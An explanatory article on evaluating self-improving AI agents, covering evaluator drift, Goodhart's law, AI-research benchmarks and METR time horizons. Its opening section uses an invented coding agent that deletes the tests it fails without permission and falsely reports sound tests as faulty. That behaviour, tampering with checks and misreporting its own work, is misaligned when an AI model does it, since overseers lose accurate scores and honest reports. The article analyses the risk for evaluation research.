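# Evaluating AI systems that can change their own evaluations

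## What does it mean for an AI system to change its own evaluation?

A self-improving AI system proposes changes to its own code, instructions or training and keeps the changes that raise its score on some test. Most current examples run on large language models, the text-generating neural networks behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Some of these systems can also affect the test. They may have access to the files that hold it, or their developers may have asked them to write and repair tests. A higher score can then come from the system getting better at its work or from the test getting easier to pass.

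### The parts

The *system* is whatever changes and receives a score. In recent work it is usually an agent, a language model that acts in steps towards a goal. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model and a *scaffold*, the program around the model that gives it instructions, memory, tools and control logic. Either part can change. Retraining the model is slow and expensive, while edits to the scaffold are quick and easy to undo. The paper counts a change as self-improvement only if the agent's own activity produced the signal for it and the change outlasts the task. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the term more broadly, to include extra computation on a single problem that leaves no lasting change. The narrower sense is more useful here because only lasting changes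 build on each other.

An *evaluator* turns an AI system's behaviour into a score. It can be test code, a benchmark (a standard set of tasks), a human grader or an *AI judge* (an AI model that grades the work of AI systems). The score is a *proxy* for a quality that people care about but cannot measure directly, such as whether software will serve its users well. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, defines self-improvement as a system helping to produce a better version of itself or its outputs, where some evaluator defines "better".

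A *held-out test* is a set of tasks that developers keep away from the system during improvement and use only to check the result.

### One turn of the loop

Yang and Xu (2026), in *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents*, built a simple loop for improving an agent that controls a simulated robot arm. The loop changes only a short text of rules and facts that the agent's language model reads, while the model itself stays fixed. In each round, the agent attempts a set of training tasks. A language model then reads the records of the failures and proposes new rules and facts. An automatic check rejects proposals that break the format, such as a "fact" containing a number that no tool measured. The agent then attempts a separate set of validation tasks three times with the old text and three times with the new text. The new text replaces the old one only if it does sufficiently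 better and is no less safe. The program records the outcome and starts the next round.

Nearly every system in this field uses some version of a loop of proposing a change, scoring it, and keeping or discarding it. The standard for keeping a change differs a good deal between systems.

The validation tasks in this loop help choose the winner, so a gain on them may be luck or may not carry over to other tasks. Yang and Xu therefore measured the result on tasks that the improvement procedure could not read, train on or modify. The texts that survived five separate runs passed between 18 and 42 more of 99 held-out episodes than the starting text did, which is decent evidence of a real gain. But task success is a proxy that does not measure collisions, and these increased too. All seven of the arm's collisions with the table on held-out tasks came from improved versions.

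Older designs handled the question of "better" differently. The Gödel machine, a theoretical design that the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 2003, rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected future reward. Today's systems mostly put a test score where the Gödel machine has a proof. EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s that modified its own problem-solving rules, leaned on a person instead. Its user interpreted the outputs and pruned the unproductive rules by hand, as Ren and colleagues recount. (The criticism is Schmidhuber's, from 1987, and Schmidhuber is also one of the survey's authors.)

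### Four degrees of influence

How much a score is worth depends on how far the system can reach into the evaluator. Four degrees are worth keeping apart.

- *Seeing scores.* The system, or the search that produces its new versions, receives a number for each version and nothing more.
- *Learning habits.* Over many rounds the system picks up regularities in the evaluator and produces work to fit them. AI judges, for example, tend to favour longer answers.
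- *Tampering.* The system can alter the evaluator or its records, and nobody gave it permission to.
- *Authorised revision.* Developers ask the system to improve the evaluator, by writing new tests, repairing faulty ones or redrafting the grading instructions. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026), an AI grader of mathematical proofs writes its own marking scheme, with human grades as the anchor.

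*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes between an evaluator with a fixed bias, an evaluator whose criteria change over time, and direct interference with the measurement. A fixed bias is easy to underrate because it never gets worse, but it can favour the same wrong kind of change in every round, and the self-improvement loop keeps those changes.

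### An example with 100 tests

Suppose a coding agent rewrites its own scaffold. Its evaluator consists of 100 programming tasks with one test each, and the score is the percentage of tests that the agent's programs pass. Ninety of the tests pass correct programs and fail incorrect ones. The other ten concern calendars, and nobody has noticed that their author mistakenly believed every fourth year is a leap year (2100 will not be one). These ten tests fail correct programs and pass programs that make the same mistake.

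| Situation | Sound tests the agent passes | Faulty tests the agent passes | Score | Tasks it really solves, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early version, sees only scores | 60 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 60% | 66 |
| Later version, sees only scores | 72 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 72% | 80 |
| Same skill, but has learned the leap-year mistake | 72 of 90 | 10 of 10 | 82% | 72 |
| Later version deletes every test it fails | 72 of 72 | none left | 100% | 80 |
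| Later version, on request, deletes the ten faulty tests | 72 of 90 | none left | 80% | 80 |

While the agent sees only its scores, they are wrong but still useful. The early version solves six calendar tasks correctly and the later version eight, but neither gets credit for them, so both scores are too low. The later version really is better, though, and the 12-point rise is close to the true rise of 14. A flawless agent would score 90, so anyone who knew about the ten bad tests and saw a score of 95 could also conclude that at least five of the agent's calendar programs were wrong.

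After more rounds, the agent's instructions include a rule to treat every fourth year as a leap year. The score rises by ten points, but the number of correct programs falls by eight. The agent has not touched any forbidden files, and judged by the score alone, the rule is a good discovery. A held-out test with correct calendar answers would reveal the drop, but one written by the same author, with the same false belief about leap years, would show an increase in the score. Keeping tasks hidden protects against an agent that has fitted itself to particular questions, but not against a mistake that both sets of questions share.

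An example of tampering starts with the version that scores 72, which fails 18 sound tests and ten faulty ones. The agent can write to the folder that holds the test files, and it deletes all 28 tests it fails, raising its score to 100%. A version that solved only 30 tasks could reach 100% in the same way, so the score no longer measures programming ability. Gong and colleagues use a similar hypothetical, in which a coding agent learns to modify its test harness (the program that runs the tests), and point out that the original tests would then fail to detect the new behaviour.

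An authorised revision can make an evaluator more accurate. The developers suspect that some tests are bad and ask the agent to remove them. If it removes exactly the ten calendar tests, its score rises from 72% to 80% (72 out of 90), which matches the share of tasks it actually solves. But the agent itself has not improved, so a chart joining the two scores would show progress that never happened. This rise in the score is *evaluator drift*, a change in scores that comes from the evaluator and not from the system.

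The request can also end badly. If the agent removes the ten faulty tests along with six sound ones that it was failing, it scores 86%. If it removes all 28 tests it was failing and reports every one as faulty, it scores 100%. A developer who sees only a score of 80%, 86% or 100% can't tell whether the agent removed only the faulty tests.

### The same edit, with and without permission

Deleting a test is the same operation whatever the reason for it. An agent might fail one of the calendar tests and also a sound test that checks whether a program can handle an empty file. Deleting either test would raise the agent's score, and the project's history would show a missing file in both cases.

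Whether a deletion is good or bad depends on whether the test was wrong and whether the agent had permission, neither of which is visible in the edit. An agent that deletes the calendar test without permission improves the evaluator, but it has still altered its own exam without anyone's consent. Deleting the empty-file test makes the evaluator worse, even if the agent has permission and breaks no access rule. Locks on the test folder enforce permission, but to find out whether a test was wrong, someone has to work out the right answer independently. Developers therefore use a *ground-truth anchor*, a fixed set of trusted answers or human labels for checking the evaluator itself. A calendar is enough to check a leap-year test, but there is no equally convenient reference for the quality of a research paper.

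This is harder because an honest repair and a self-serving one both start with the tests that the agent fails. Ten of the 28 tests that the agent fails are faulty, and none of the 72 that it passes are, so its failures are a sensible place to look for faults. But this is true only while the agent's own beliefs are right. The version that has learned the leap-year mistake passes all ten faulty tests and fails 18 sound ones. If that version cleans up the tests by going through its failures, every deletion it makes will be an error. The basic difficulty with putting the evaluator inside the loop is that this can happen without any intent to cheat.

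### Goodhart's law

The general principle behind these cases is Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a reliable guide to what it used to track once people start steering by it. The law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who was writing about monetary policy in 1975. His original remark, quoted in *Embedded Agency* (2019), was that any pattern in statistical data "will tend to collapse" once someone uses it as a means of control.

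*Embedded Agency* lists four mechanisms, following earlier work by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. The mildest, *regressional* Goodhart, requires only an imperfect correlation between proxy and goal. Suppose the search produces 100 candidate versions of the coding agent, all equally good on the ninety sound tests. Each independently has a one-in-ten chance of making the leap-year mistake on any given calendar task. The average candidate makes the mistake once, but the loop keeps the top scorer, and the chance that at least one candidate makes it four or more times is about 72%. Choosing the highest score therefore favours the errors that the score rewards, even if no candidate had any information about the tests.

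*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when strong optimisation pushes a system into conditions where the proxy no longer correlates with the goal as it did before. This can happen without warning, because weaker optimisation may never reach those conditions. In *causal* Goodhart, someone raises the proxy in a way that does not advance the goal, as with the deleted tests. In *adversarial* Goodhart, another agent exploits the proxy to pursue its own aims.

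Proxies can still be useful. The invented evaluator ranked the early and later versions correctly even though a tenth of its tests were faulty. The risk depends on how hard the system optimises and how large the gap between proxy and goal can grow. Chen and colleagues describe how true quality typically rises, peaks and then falls as optimisation against a learned evaluator's score continues. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study the gap mathematically and find that its distribution matters. In their example of over-optimisation, extreme values are rare for the goal but much less rare for the gap. The coding agent is a rough parallel. While all 100 tests stay in place, its score can exceed the number of tasks it solves by at most ten, because only ten tests reward wrong answers. That limit no longer applies once the agent can delete tests.

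### Why this has become a practical question

AI systems now do much of the work of building AI systems. At Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase as of May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Before February 2025 the figure was in the low single digits. Anthropic concedes that code volume is a crude measure. In September 2026 it gave a broader one, saying that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, according to Campbell (2026), *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

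AI systems are also doing more of the evaluation. An automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes to Anthropic's code before they are merged, and when the company reports how often Claude's coding sessions succeed, a Claude judge decides what counts as success. There are good reasons for this. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, argue that fixed benchmarks go out of date quickly and that human evaluation cannot keep pace with a growing system, so they make automated evaluation a standing part of the improvement cycle. Of the 1,250 papers in the survey by Chen and colleagues, 318 are about building or improving evaluators, and 82% of those date from 2026. The 82% figure probably overstates the trend, since the survey looked specifically for such papers and its search favoured recent ones.

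Loops that rewrite their own definition of "better" without human review are still rare in that literature. In most of the work, an automatic signal drives the improvement and people audit the results. In an Anthropic project from April 2026, for example, Claude agents designed every experiment on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, but humans picked the problem and wrote the scoring rubric.

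## How do benchmarks score AI research and engineering?

A benchmark for AI research gives an agent a research problem, a computer and a deadline, then scores the result. Few of these problems have a single right answer. An agent that tries to speed up a training program might make it 5% faster or five times faster, and the benchmark's designers must decide how to score each result. They also decide what to compare it with, how long the agent may work and how many attempts it gets. These decisions can change whether the AI or a human expert scores higher.

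### RE-Bench

*RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared AI agents with human experts on the same seven open-ended problems in machine-learning engineering, at equal time budgets. Sixty-one experts made 71 eight-hour attempts. The 568 hours of skilled work this required may be why most of the other benchmarks described here use existing human results.

Each problem comes with a *starting solution*, a program that works but leaves room for improvement, and a *reference solution*, a strong answer that the benchmark's makers prepared. The contestant works on the problem until time runs out, and scoring code then measures the result. The raw measurements come in different units, such as seconds for one problem and prediction error for another, so they can't be averaged directly. RE-Bench therefore *normalises* them, converting them to a common scale on which the starting solution scores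 0 and the reference solution scores 1. A contestant who beats the reference solution scores above 1.

The human attempts also suggest that the scale can tell strong work from weak. Of these attempts, 82% scored above zero and 24% matched or beat the reference score of 1. The scale would have separated them poorly if nearly every expert had scored zero or nearly every expert had reached 1.

Scoring code of this kind can check that a program runs and how well it does on the chosen measure, but it can't check everything a solution should do. For instance, a faster program might give wrong answers on inputs that the tests don't include. The scale also depends on the reference solutions being about equally hard to match, since a weak reference makes a score of 1 easy to reach.

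### Working out a normalised score

Suppose the task is to speed up a program. The starting version takes 300 seconds and the reference version takes 100 (both numbers are invented). The simplest formula is:

score = (starting time − new time) / (starting time − reference time)

An agent that gets the program down to 150 seconds scores (300 − 150) / (300 − 100) = 0.75. But engineers usually think about speed in ratios, where going from 300 to 150 seconds is as big a step as going from 150 to 75. To score speed that way, we take the logarithm of every time before applying the same formula. The agent then scores log(300/150) / log(300/100) = 0.63.

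| New time | Score using seconds | Score using logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| 300 seconds (starting solution) | 0 | 0 |
| 150 seconds | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| 100 seconds (reference solution) | 1 | 1 |
| 60 seconds | 1.20 | 1.46 |
| 10 seconds | 1.45 | 3.10 |

The two scales match at 0 and 1 because we built them that way, and they differ most for the best results. Cutting the time from 60 seconds to 10 adds a quarter of a point on one scale and more than one and a half points on the other. This difference matters a lot in averages, because one very high score can outweigh several zeros. An agent that scores 3.10 on one problem and zero on six others averages 0.44, which beats an agent that scores 0.40 on all seven, though few people would choose the first agent except perhaps for that one problem.

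This worry also applies to real results. Chi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI4AI-Bench*, give an example using perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts text, where 1 is perfect. A reduction from 53.4 to 16.2 covers 71% of the distance to perfection on a linear scale, but only 30% on a logarithmic scale. They argue that the logarithmic scale is the right one because perplexity is itself an exponential.

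### Best of k

AI agents can attempt a problem many times at little cost, so researchers often report *best-of-k*, the highest score among k separate attempts. Wijk and colleagues used this measure to compare human experts and agents at several limits on total time per problem. The best agents scored four times as high as the experts with two hours, but the experts were narrowly ahead with eight hours. The experts scored twice as high as the best agent with 32 hours spread over different attempts.

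An invented example shows how the ranking of agent and human can flip with more time. An agent works in half-hour runs. It finds a quick fix that scores 0.6 in 30% of them and nothing in the rest. A human expert spends most of the first two hours reading the code and scores only 0.1 by then, but reaches 0.7 after eight hours.

The agent can complete four runs in two hours, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%. Its average best score is therefore about 0.46, far above the human's 0.1. In eight hours it can complete 16 runs and will almost certainly score 0.6, but by then the human scores higher. Another 48 runs would not help, because repetition cannot raise the agent's score above the best it can achieve in a single run.

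Humans benefit from repetition too. If every attempt had the same 24% chance of matching the reference solution, the best of four would match it about 67% of the time. (The real figure would probably be lower, because some problems are harder than others and the failures would cluster there.)

Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2026) saw a similar ceiling in *MLS-Bench* when they gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro more attempts and more rounds of experiments. Scores on simpler tasks often rose but soon levelled off. On a complex deep-learning task, extra attempts did not bring the model up to the best human method it had been shown at the start.

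Best-of-k also assumes that someone can tell which attempt is best. That's easy with a quick, accurate test, but without one, a user with ten candidate solutions may be hardly better off than a user with one. A noisy score also brings back regressional Goodhart. If ten runs are all truly worth 0.50 and random measurement error is typically 0.05, the highest score will be about 0.58 on average. Running the winner again on fresh data removes this inflation, but that can be expensive for a large training job.

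### What has changed since 2024

RE-Bench's published comparison used the AI models of 2024, so its finding that experts pull ahead after eight hours is out of date. Human experts have also started using AI. METR, the research organisation that created RE-Bench, reports a pilot in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants had eight hours of active human time to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that trains an existing model further. METR randomly assigned them one of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

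This result is a ratio between two assisted groups on one task, so it doesn't show how either group would compare with an unaided expert. But it is easier to interpret than a normalised score, because readers can understand "the same result in 4.4 hours instead of eight" without knowing whether a score of 0.8 is impressive. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also measures performance in human time, using a time horizon, which is the length of task that a model can complete with a given probability.

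### Borrowing a human result

Competitions and published papers already contain plenty of human results, and it is far cheaper to reuse them than to pay dozens of experts.

*MLE-bench* (2024) scores an agent by the medal its entry would have earned in each of 75 past competitions on Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive models. In *PaperBench* (2025), the agent tries to replicate the experiments in one of 20 prominent machine-learning papers from 2024. An AI judge marks the work against a rubric, a detailed list of criteria that the paper's authors approved. *AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues, 2026) compares the agent's result with the best published one on each of 20 problems and gives the agent no starting code.

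Other benchmarks set tasks closer to a whole research project. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) gives agents the code from five award-level 2025 papers with each paper's new method removed, and the agents must come up with something at least as good. *EXP-Bench* (Kon, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a research question from a published paper and incomplete code, and they must design the experiment, run it and draw a conclusion.

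| Benchmark | Grader | Budget per attempt | First published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench | Score on hidden answers, turned into a medal | 24 hours, one GPU | At least a bronze medal in 16.9% of competitions |
| PaperBench | AI judge with a rubric | 12 hours, one GPU | Average replication score of 21% |
| AIRS-Bench | Score on a test set, compared with the published record | 24 hours, one GPU | Beat the record on 4 of 20 tasks |
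| ResearchGym | The original paper's evaluation code | 12 to 24 hours, one GPU, $10 to $20 | Improved on the supplied baselines in 1 of 15 runs |
| EXP-Bench | Comparison with the original experiment | Hardware varies by experiment | 0.5% of experiments complete and executable |

(A GPU is the type of chip that does most AI computation.) The percentages in the last column measure very different things, so they shouldn't be used to rank the benchmarks by difficulty. They also come from older models. AIRS-Bench appeared in February 2026, but the models tested on it included GPT-4o and o3-mini, which were already well behind the best available.

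A Kaggle grader can check predictions against hidden answers without human judgement, but whether a score earns a medal depends on who else entered. A tiny gain in accuracy might move an entry up hundreds of places in a crowded competition, while a real advance might move it up only two places in a small one. The medal count is also meaningful only if the model didn't learn the winning solutions, many of which are public, during training.

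MLE-bench scores have risen a lot. The blog post *AI4AI-Bench: Can Coding Agents Improve AI Training Algorithms?* (2026) reports that Frontis-MA1, a fairly small model trained specifically to write and improve machine-learning programs, scored 71.21% on MLE-Bench Lite, a shorter version of the benchmark, with 12 hours per task. The Lite version contains easier competitions, so the jump from 16.9% overstates the progress, though it has clearly been substantial.

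Replication is harder to grade by machine because it has so many parts. PaperBench's rubrics contain 8,316 items, or more than 400 per paper. An agent can therefore earn partial credit, and how much it earns depends on how the items are weighted. Suppose a rubric gives 40 points for writing the right code, 20 for running it and 40 for matching the paper's results. An agent that writes all the code but runs none of it gets 40, and so might an agent that runs a simplified version and matches some of the results. The first agent might be close to a full replication, or its code might never work. Running the code would settle some of the items, but the score for faithfully implementing the paper's idea depends on the AI judge's reading of the code.

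Grading in AIRS-Bench is simple. In one task, the agent predicts how similar two sentences are in meaning, and a short program computes the correlation with human ratings. The published record is 0.854. Scoring against this record assumes that it is accurate and that it came from a serious attempt at the problem, but a record on an obscure dataset may have stood for years because nobody tried to beat it. AIRS-Bench's normalised scale runs from 0 for the weakest valid solution to 1 for the human record. The weakest valid solution depends on which attempts the researchers include, so a deliberately written starting solution would be a more stable zero point.

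### Removing the method from a published paper

After removing each paper's method to create ResearchGym's tasks, Garikaparthi and colleagues put it back and confirmed that their version of the evaluation reproduced the published scores with only small deviations. So they know that a good answer exists and that the grader rewards it. Each task also includes the older methods that the paper improved on, whose scores serve as a lower bound.

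The normalised score, which divides the agent's score by that of the withheld method, is less helpful. If an older method is 80% accurate and the withheld one is 84% accurate, an agent that resubmits the older method gets 80/84, or about 0.95. On a scale like RE-Bench's, it would get 0. The number of runs that beat the supplied baselines is therefore more informative. An agent using OpenAI's GPT-5 beat them in one of 15 runs. It completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average, and its performance levelled off after about nine hours.

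Yet the one successful run also beat the method from the original paper, which the organisers of a leading conference had picked out as a highlight. Judged by the best of its 15 runs, the agent could do research at the level of a top conference, but judged by the average, it could barely do research at all. Both descriptions are accurate, and which one matters depends on whether the user can afford 15 runs and recognise the good one. Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI, showed a similar gap between their best and usual work.

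Newer models do much better on a test of this type. FrontierCS 2, from the University of California, Berkeley, deletes the key contribution from the code of 48 published computer science papers and gives agents five hours, without internet access, to write something better. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* that Claude Opus 5.5 beat the original code on 28 of the 48 tasks. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 each beat it on 26, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra beat it on 22.

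The tasks come from computer science in general, so 28 out of 48 isn't directly comparable with one in 15. The agents also had an advantage, because they started with the problem already chosen and an evaluation already in place. The authors had to find a problem worth solving and show that it could be solved, and many of them presumably stopped improving their code once it was good enough to publish. Still, beating working research code more than half the time in five hours is a strong result, and it makes the ResearchGym numbers look dated.

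EXP-Bench covers more of the research process, including experimental design and conclusions. It has the same problem as rubrics, because a grader that compares an agent's experiment with the one in the paper can mark down a sound alternative. The 2025 version of *EXP-Bench* found that agents struggled both to plan complex experiments and to write code that ran reliably. A single success rate would not distinguish between these failures, which is a good reason to grade the stages separately even if the grading is less certain.

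### Asking for a new method

An agent can do well on most of these benchmarks by careful tuning, such as training a model for longer, adjusting a few settings, or averaging the predictions of several models. This is useful, but it mostly improves one model on one dataset. A better training method could improve every later model, so it matters much more for AI systems that improve AI systems. Three benchmarks from 2026 try to measure the ability to find such methods.

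MLS-Bench has 140 tasks in 12 areas of machine learning. Lyu and colleagues let the agent change only one component of a larger program, such as the part that updates a model during training. They lock the evaluation code and general settings, such as the length of training, and limit the size of the model. The size limit proved necessary because, when they removed it, some agents submitted larger models, and a few of these beat the best human method without containing a better idea.

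The agent sees at least three strong human methods, with their code, and has 20 actions and three test runs to improve on them. Its method must then work in at least three settings, for example on different datasets or with models of different sizes. For each measurement, the worst of the human methods scores 0 and the best scores 0.5. Where the measurement has a natural maximum, the formula is:

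score = ((result − worst) / (maximum − worst))^γ

The exponent γ is the value that makes the best human method score exactly 0.5. If the worst human method is 70% accurate, the best is 80% and the maximum is 100%, γ is about 0.63. An agent that reaches 82% accuracy then scores 0.56.

Lyu and colleagues combine the scores from the three settings using the geometric mean, which is the cube root of their product. Scores of 0.60, 0.60 and 0.05 have an ordinary average of 0.42 but a geometric mean of 0.26. They chose this to penalize methods that work in two settings and fail in the third, which is probably the right choice if the aim is to find methods that other people can reuse.

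The best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 36.0 out of 100, compared with 42.6 for the best human methods. The human figure is below 50 because different methods win in different settings. The agent beat the human methods in two of the 12 areas, robotics and optimisation. The overall gap seems fairly small, given that people developed those methods over years and the agent had three test runs. But Lyu and colleagues were less impressed after experts read the submissions, because most combined pieces of methods the agents had just seen and presented the combination as new.

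 The grading code can measure whether a method works, but it took human readers to judge whether the method was new.

Two further experiments by Lyu and colleagues bear on self-improving systems. In the first, an automated search optimised a method using its scores in only two of the three settings. Those scores held steady or rose, while the score in the hidden setting fell. In the second, agents could divide a fixed amount of computing power between small trial runs and large ones, as researchers who train language models have to do. Four of the five models did worse when given this choice. Developers of research agents have since begun testing their designs on the benchmark. *JANUS* (2026), for example, relies mainly on a 30-task version of it.

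AI4AI-Bench gives the agent more freedom and checks the result more strictly. Chi and colleagues give the agent the complete code of a research project and four hours on one GPU to improve how the project trains or modifies its model. The agent can run a quick, approximate test as often as it likes, but it submits only its code. For the eight tasks that involve training, the benchmark then trains a new model from scratch for up to 12 hours, and an evaluator that the agent never had access to scores the result. The original code goes through the same process. The agent therefore can't gain by reporting a result that its code doesn't produce, or by submitting a model that it trained in some other way. On some tasks, however, the quick test draws on the same body of data as the final one, so the two aren't fully separate.

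On this scale, a model that has learned nothing scores 0, the original code scores 0.1 and a perfect result scores 1. Six systems averaged 0.166 across 290 attempts, and Claude Opus 5 did best with 0.250. A failed attempt can lose at most 0.1, while a successful one can gain up to 0.9, so a few large gains can outweigh many losses in the average. For example, four attempts at 0.05 and one at 0.40 average 0.12, which is above the original code even though four of the five made things worse. Of the 290 attempts, 124 scored below the original code. A perfect result is also often impossible. A perplexity of 1, for instance, would require a model to predict every word of a text with certainty, which no training method will achieve. The low average therefore doesn't show that the agents missed most of the improvements they could have made.

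Chi and colleagues also sorted the submissions by what the agents had changed. Of the 263 that changed anything, 141 only altered how the program ran, such as its settings or the length of training, and their scores averaged 0.126. The other 122 changed how the model learned, and averaged 0.226. When the researchers had the agents reason more before acting, the share of submissions in this second group rose from 8% to 64%, and the average score rose from 0.094 to 0.196. Telling agents to change the learning method might not raise their scores, however, because these agents chose for themselves what to change, and those that saw a promising idea may have been more capable to begin with.

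An agent can also change the learning method without inventing anything. The blog post on AI4AI-Bench describes a task in which an agent replaced the project's training method with imitation learning and got a perfect score. Imitation learning, in which a model learns by copying good examples, is decades old. In another task, an agent turned a one-step procedure for shrinking a model into three stages that included further training, and cut perplexity from 53.4 to 13. The original procedure involved no training, so part of that gain may have come from the extra computation. Both changes are sensible engineering decisions, but the evaluator cannot distinguish them from discoveries.

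FrontierML, which the startup Synthetic Sciences released in November 2026, requires agents to invent their own tests of progress and decide how far to trust them. It consists of 25 open research problems, and agents get 12 hours and access to powerful GPUs for each (Radar Digital, *FrontierML*, 2026). A reserved evaluation scores the final model or method only after the agent finishes. Claude Fable 5.2 came first of five models with an average of 0.523, and no model reached what the designers count as high performance on any problem. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) likewise found that agents fell well short of matching one recent human invention.

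Of these designs, FrontierML comes closest to the situation of a system that writes its own evaluator, because an agent whose own test is poor can spend 12 hours improving the wrong thing. The reserved evaluation can reveal that mistake, but it scores only the finished product, so an agent that measured its progress badly and got lucky gets the same score as one that measured it well.

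## What does a time horizon measure, and how reliable is it?

Most benchmark scores are meaningful only within a single benchmark. A time horizon instead expresses performance in hours of human work, so a model from 2019 and one from 2026 can appear on the same graph. METR's time horizons have become one of the best-known measures of AI progress, and many forecasts of automated AI research use them.

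AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with a METR researcher, uses the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which has a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. This means that the model succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person that long. The horizon measures how long the tasks take a person, not how long the model can work alone, so it would be the same whether the model finished in ten minutes or ran all night.

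### How METR calculates a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) starts with a set of 170 tasks, mostly in software. The easiest take a few seconds, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four file names. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours. The set also includes the seven RE-Bench problems.

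The first step is to time people. METR recorded more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours, by people who had the relevant skills but no inside knowledge of the project. A task's *human time* is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, a type of average in which one very slow attempt counts for less. Each AI agent then attempts the same tasks, usually several times, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the agent's results:

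log(p / (1 − p)) = β × log₂(h / t)

Here t is the time a task takes a human, p is the agent's chance of success on it, and h is the 50% horizon. The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds of success. When t equals h, the right side is zero, so p is 50%. Each doubling of t lowers the left side by β, so a large β means success falls quickly as tasks get longer. The average β in the original study was roughly 0.6, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025).

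Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of four hours and a β of 0.6. A 16-hour task is two doublings longer, so the logarithm of the odds is −1.2 and the chance of success is about 23%. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, whose logarithm is 1.39, so the 80% horizon is 1.39 / 0.6 = 2.3 doublings below four hours, or about 48 minutes. Kwa and colleagues also found that 80% horizons were about five times shorter than 50% horizons.

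The logistic curve is a convenient choice, and other curves are possible. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) also tries exponential decay, in which an agent runs the same risk of failure with every extra minute of human work that a task contains. The two curves can share a 50% horizon and still differ a lot elsewhere:

| Human time of task | Success, logistic curve | Success, exponential decay |
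|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 92% | 96% |
| 48 minutes | 80% | 87% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 23% | 6% |

Both curves ranked the models in nearly the same order and gave similar time horizons on Project Euler's mathematics problems. The choice of curve matters more for predicting how often an agent will complete a task four times as long as its horizon.

The logistic curve has only two parameters, so METR (2026) cautions that the 80% horizon isn't an independent estimate. If an agent gets better at very long tasks and stays the same on short ones, the fitted curve becomes flatter, and the reported 80% horizon can fall even though the agent hasn't got worse at any task.

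### The trend and its flat stretch

Kwa and colleagues plotted each model's horizon against its release date and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, reaching around 50 minutes with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In January, METR (2026) enlarged the task set to 228 and raised the number of tasks that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. With the new set, the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. Most of the change in the horizons came from the new tasks and from random noise between runs, so part of the apparent speed-up is a small case of evaluator drift.

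METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this using 26 models' results on the 228 tasks. They let difficulty rise with human time along a flexible curve, and the curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a half-hour task in this set is hardly more difficult for AI than a two-minute one. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on the graph.

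The flexible curve predicted success on held-out tasks better than the standard one on all 12 measures Nguyen and Fithian tried. It changed the estimates most for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, moving some of those estimates outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. But these are old models (GPT-4's horizon is about 4 minutes), so the flat stretch matters more for the history of AI progress than for judging current systems. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. When they estimated each model's underlying ability without converting it into time, the rescaled estimates nearly matched METR's original horizons. So the graph may be a good record of ability even where its conversion into minutes is inaccurate.

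The reanalysis also changes what "50%" means. If each run succeeded independently with its predicted probability, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would be all successes or all failures. The actual figure was 83%. This suggests that an agent at its horizon tends to succeed consistently on some tasks and fail consistently on others, rather than having an even chance on each. If it has failed a task, five more attempts will often fail too.

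### How long does a task take a person?

A more basic problem is that the human times are uncertain. METR typically has about four human attempts per task, and people often fail. In one group of 558 attempts, 286 succeeded. For 29% of the 228 tasks, METR had no usable timing, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with this uncertainty included, which widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3, so a reported 12 hours could be anything from about 5 to 28. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. Suppose two people finish a task in three and five hours, and two others give up after eight. The successes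 alone give a human time of 3.9 hours, but half of these people would have needed more than eight hours or would never have finished.

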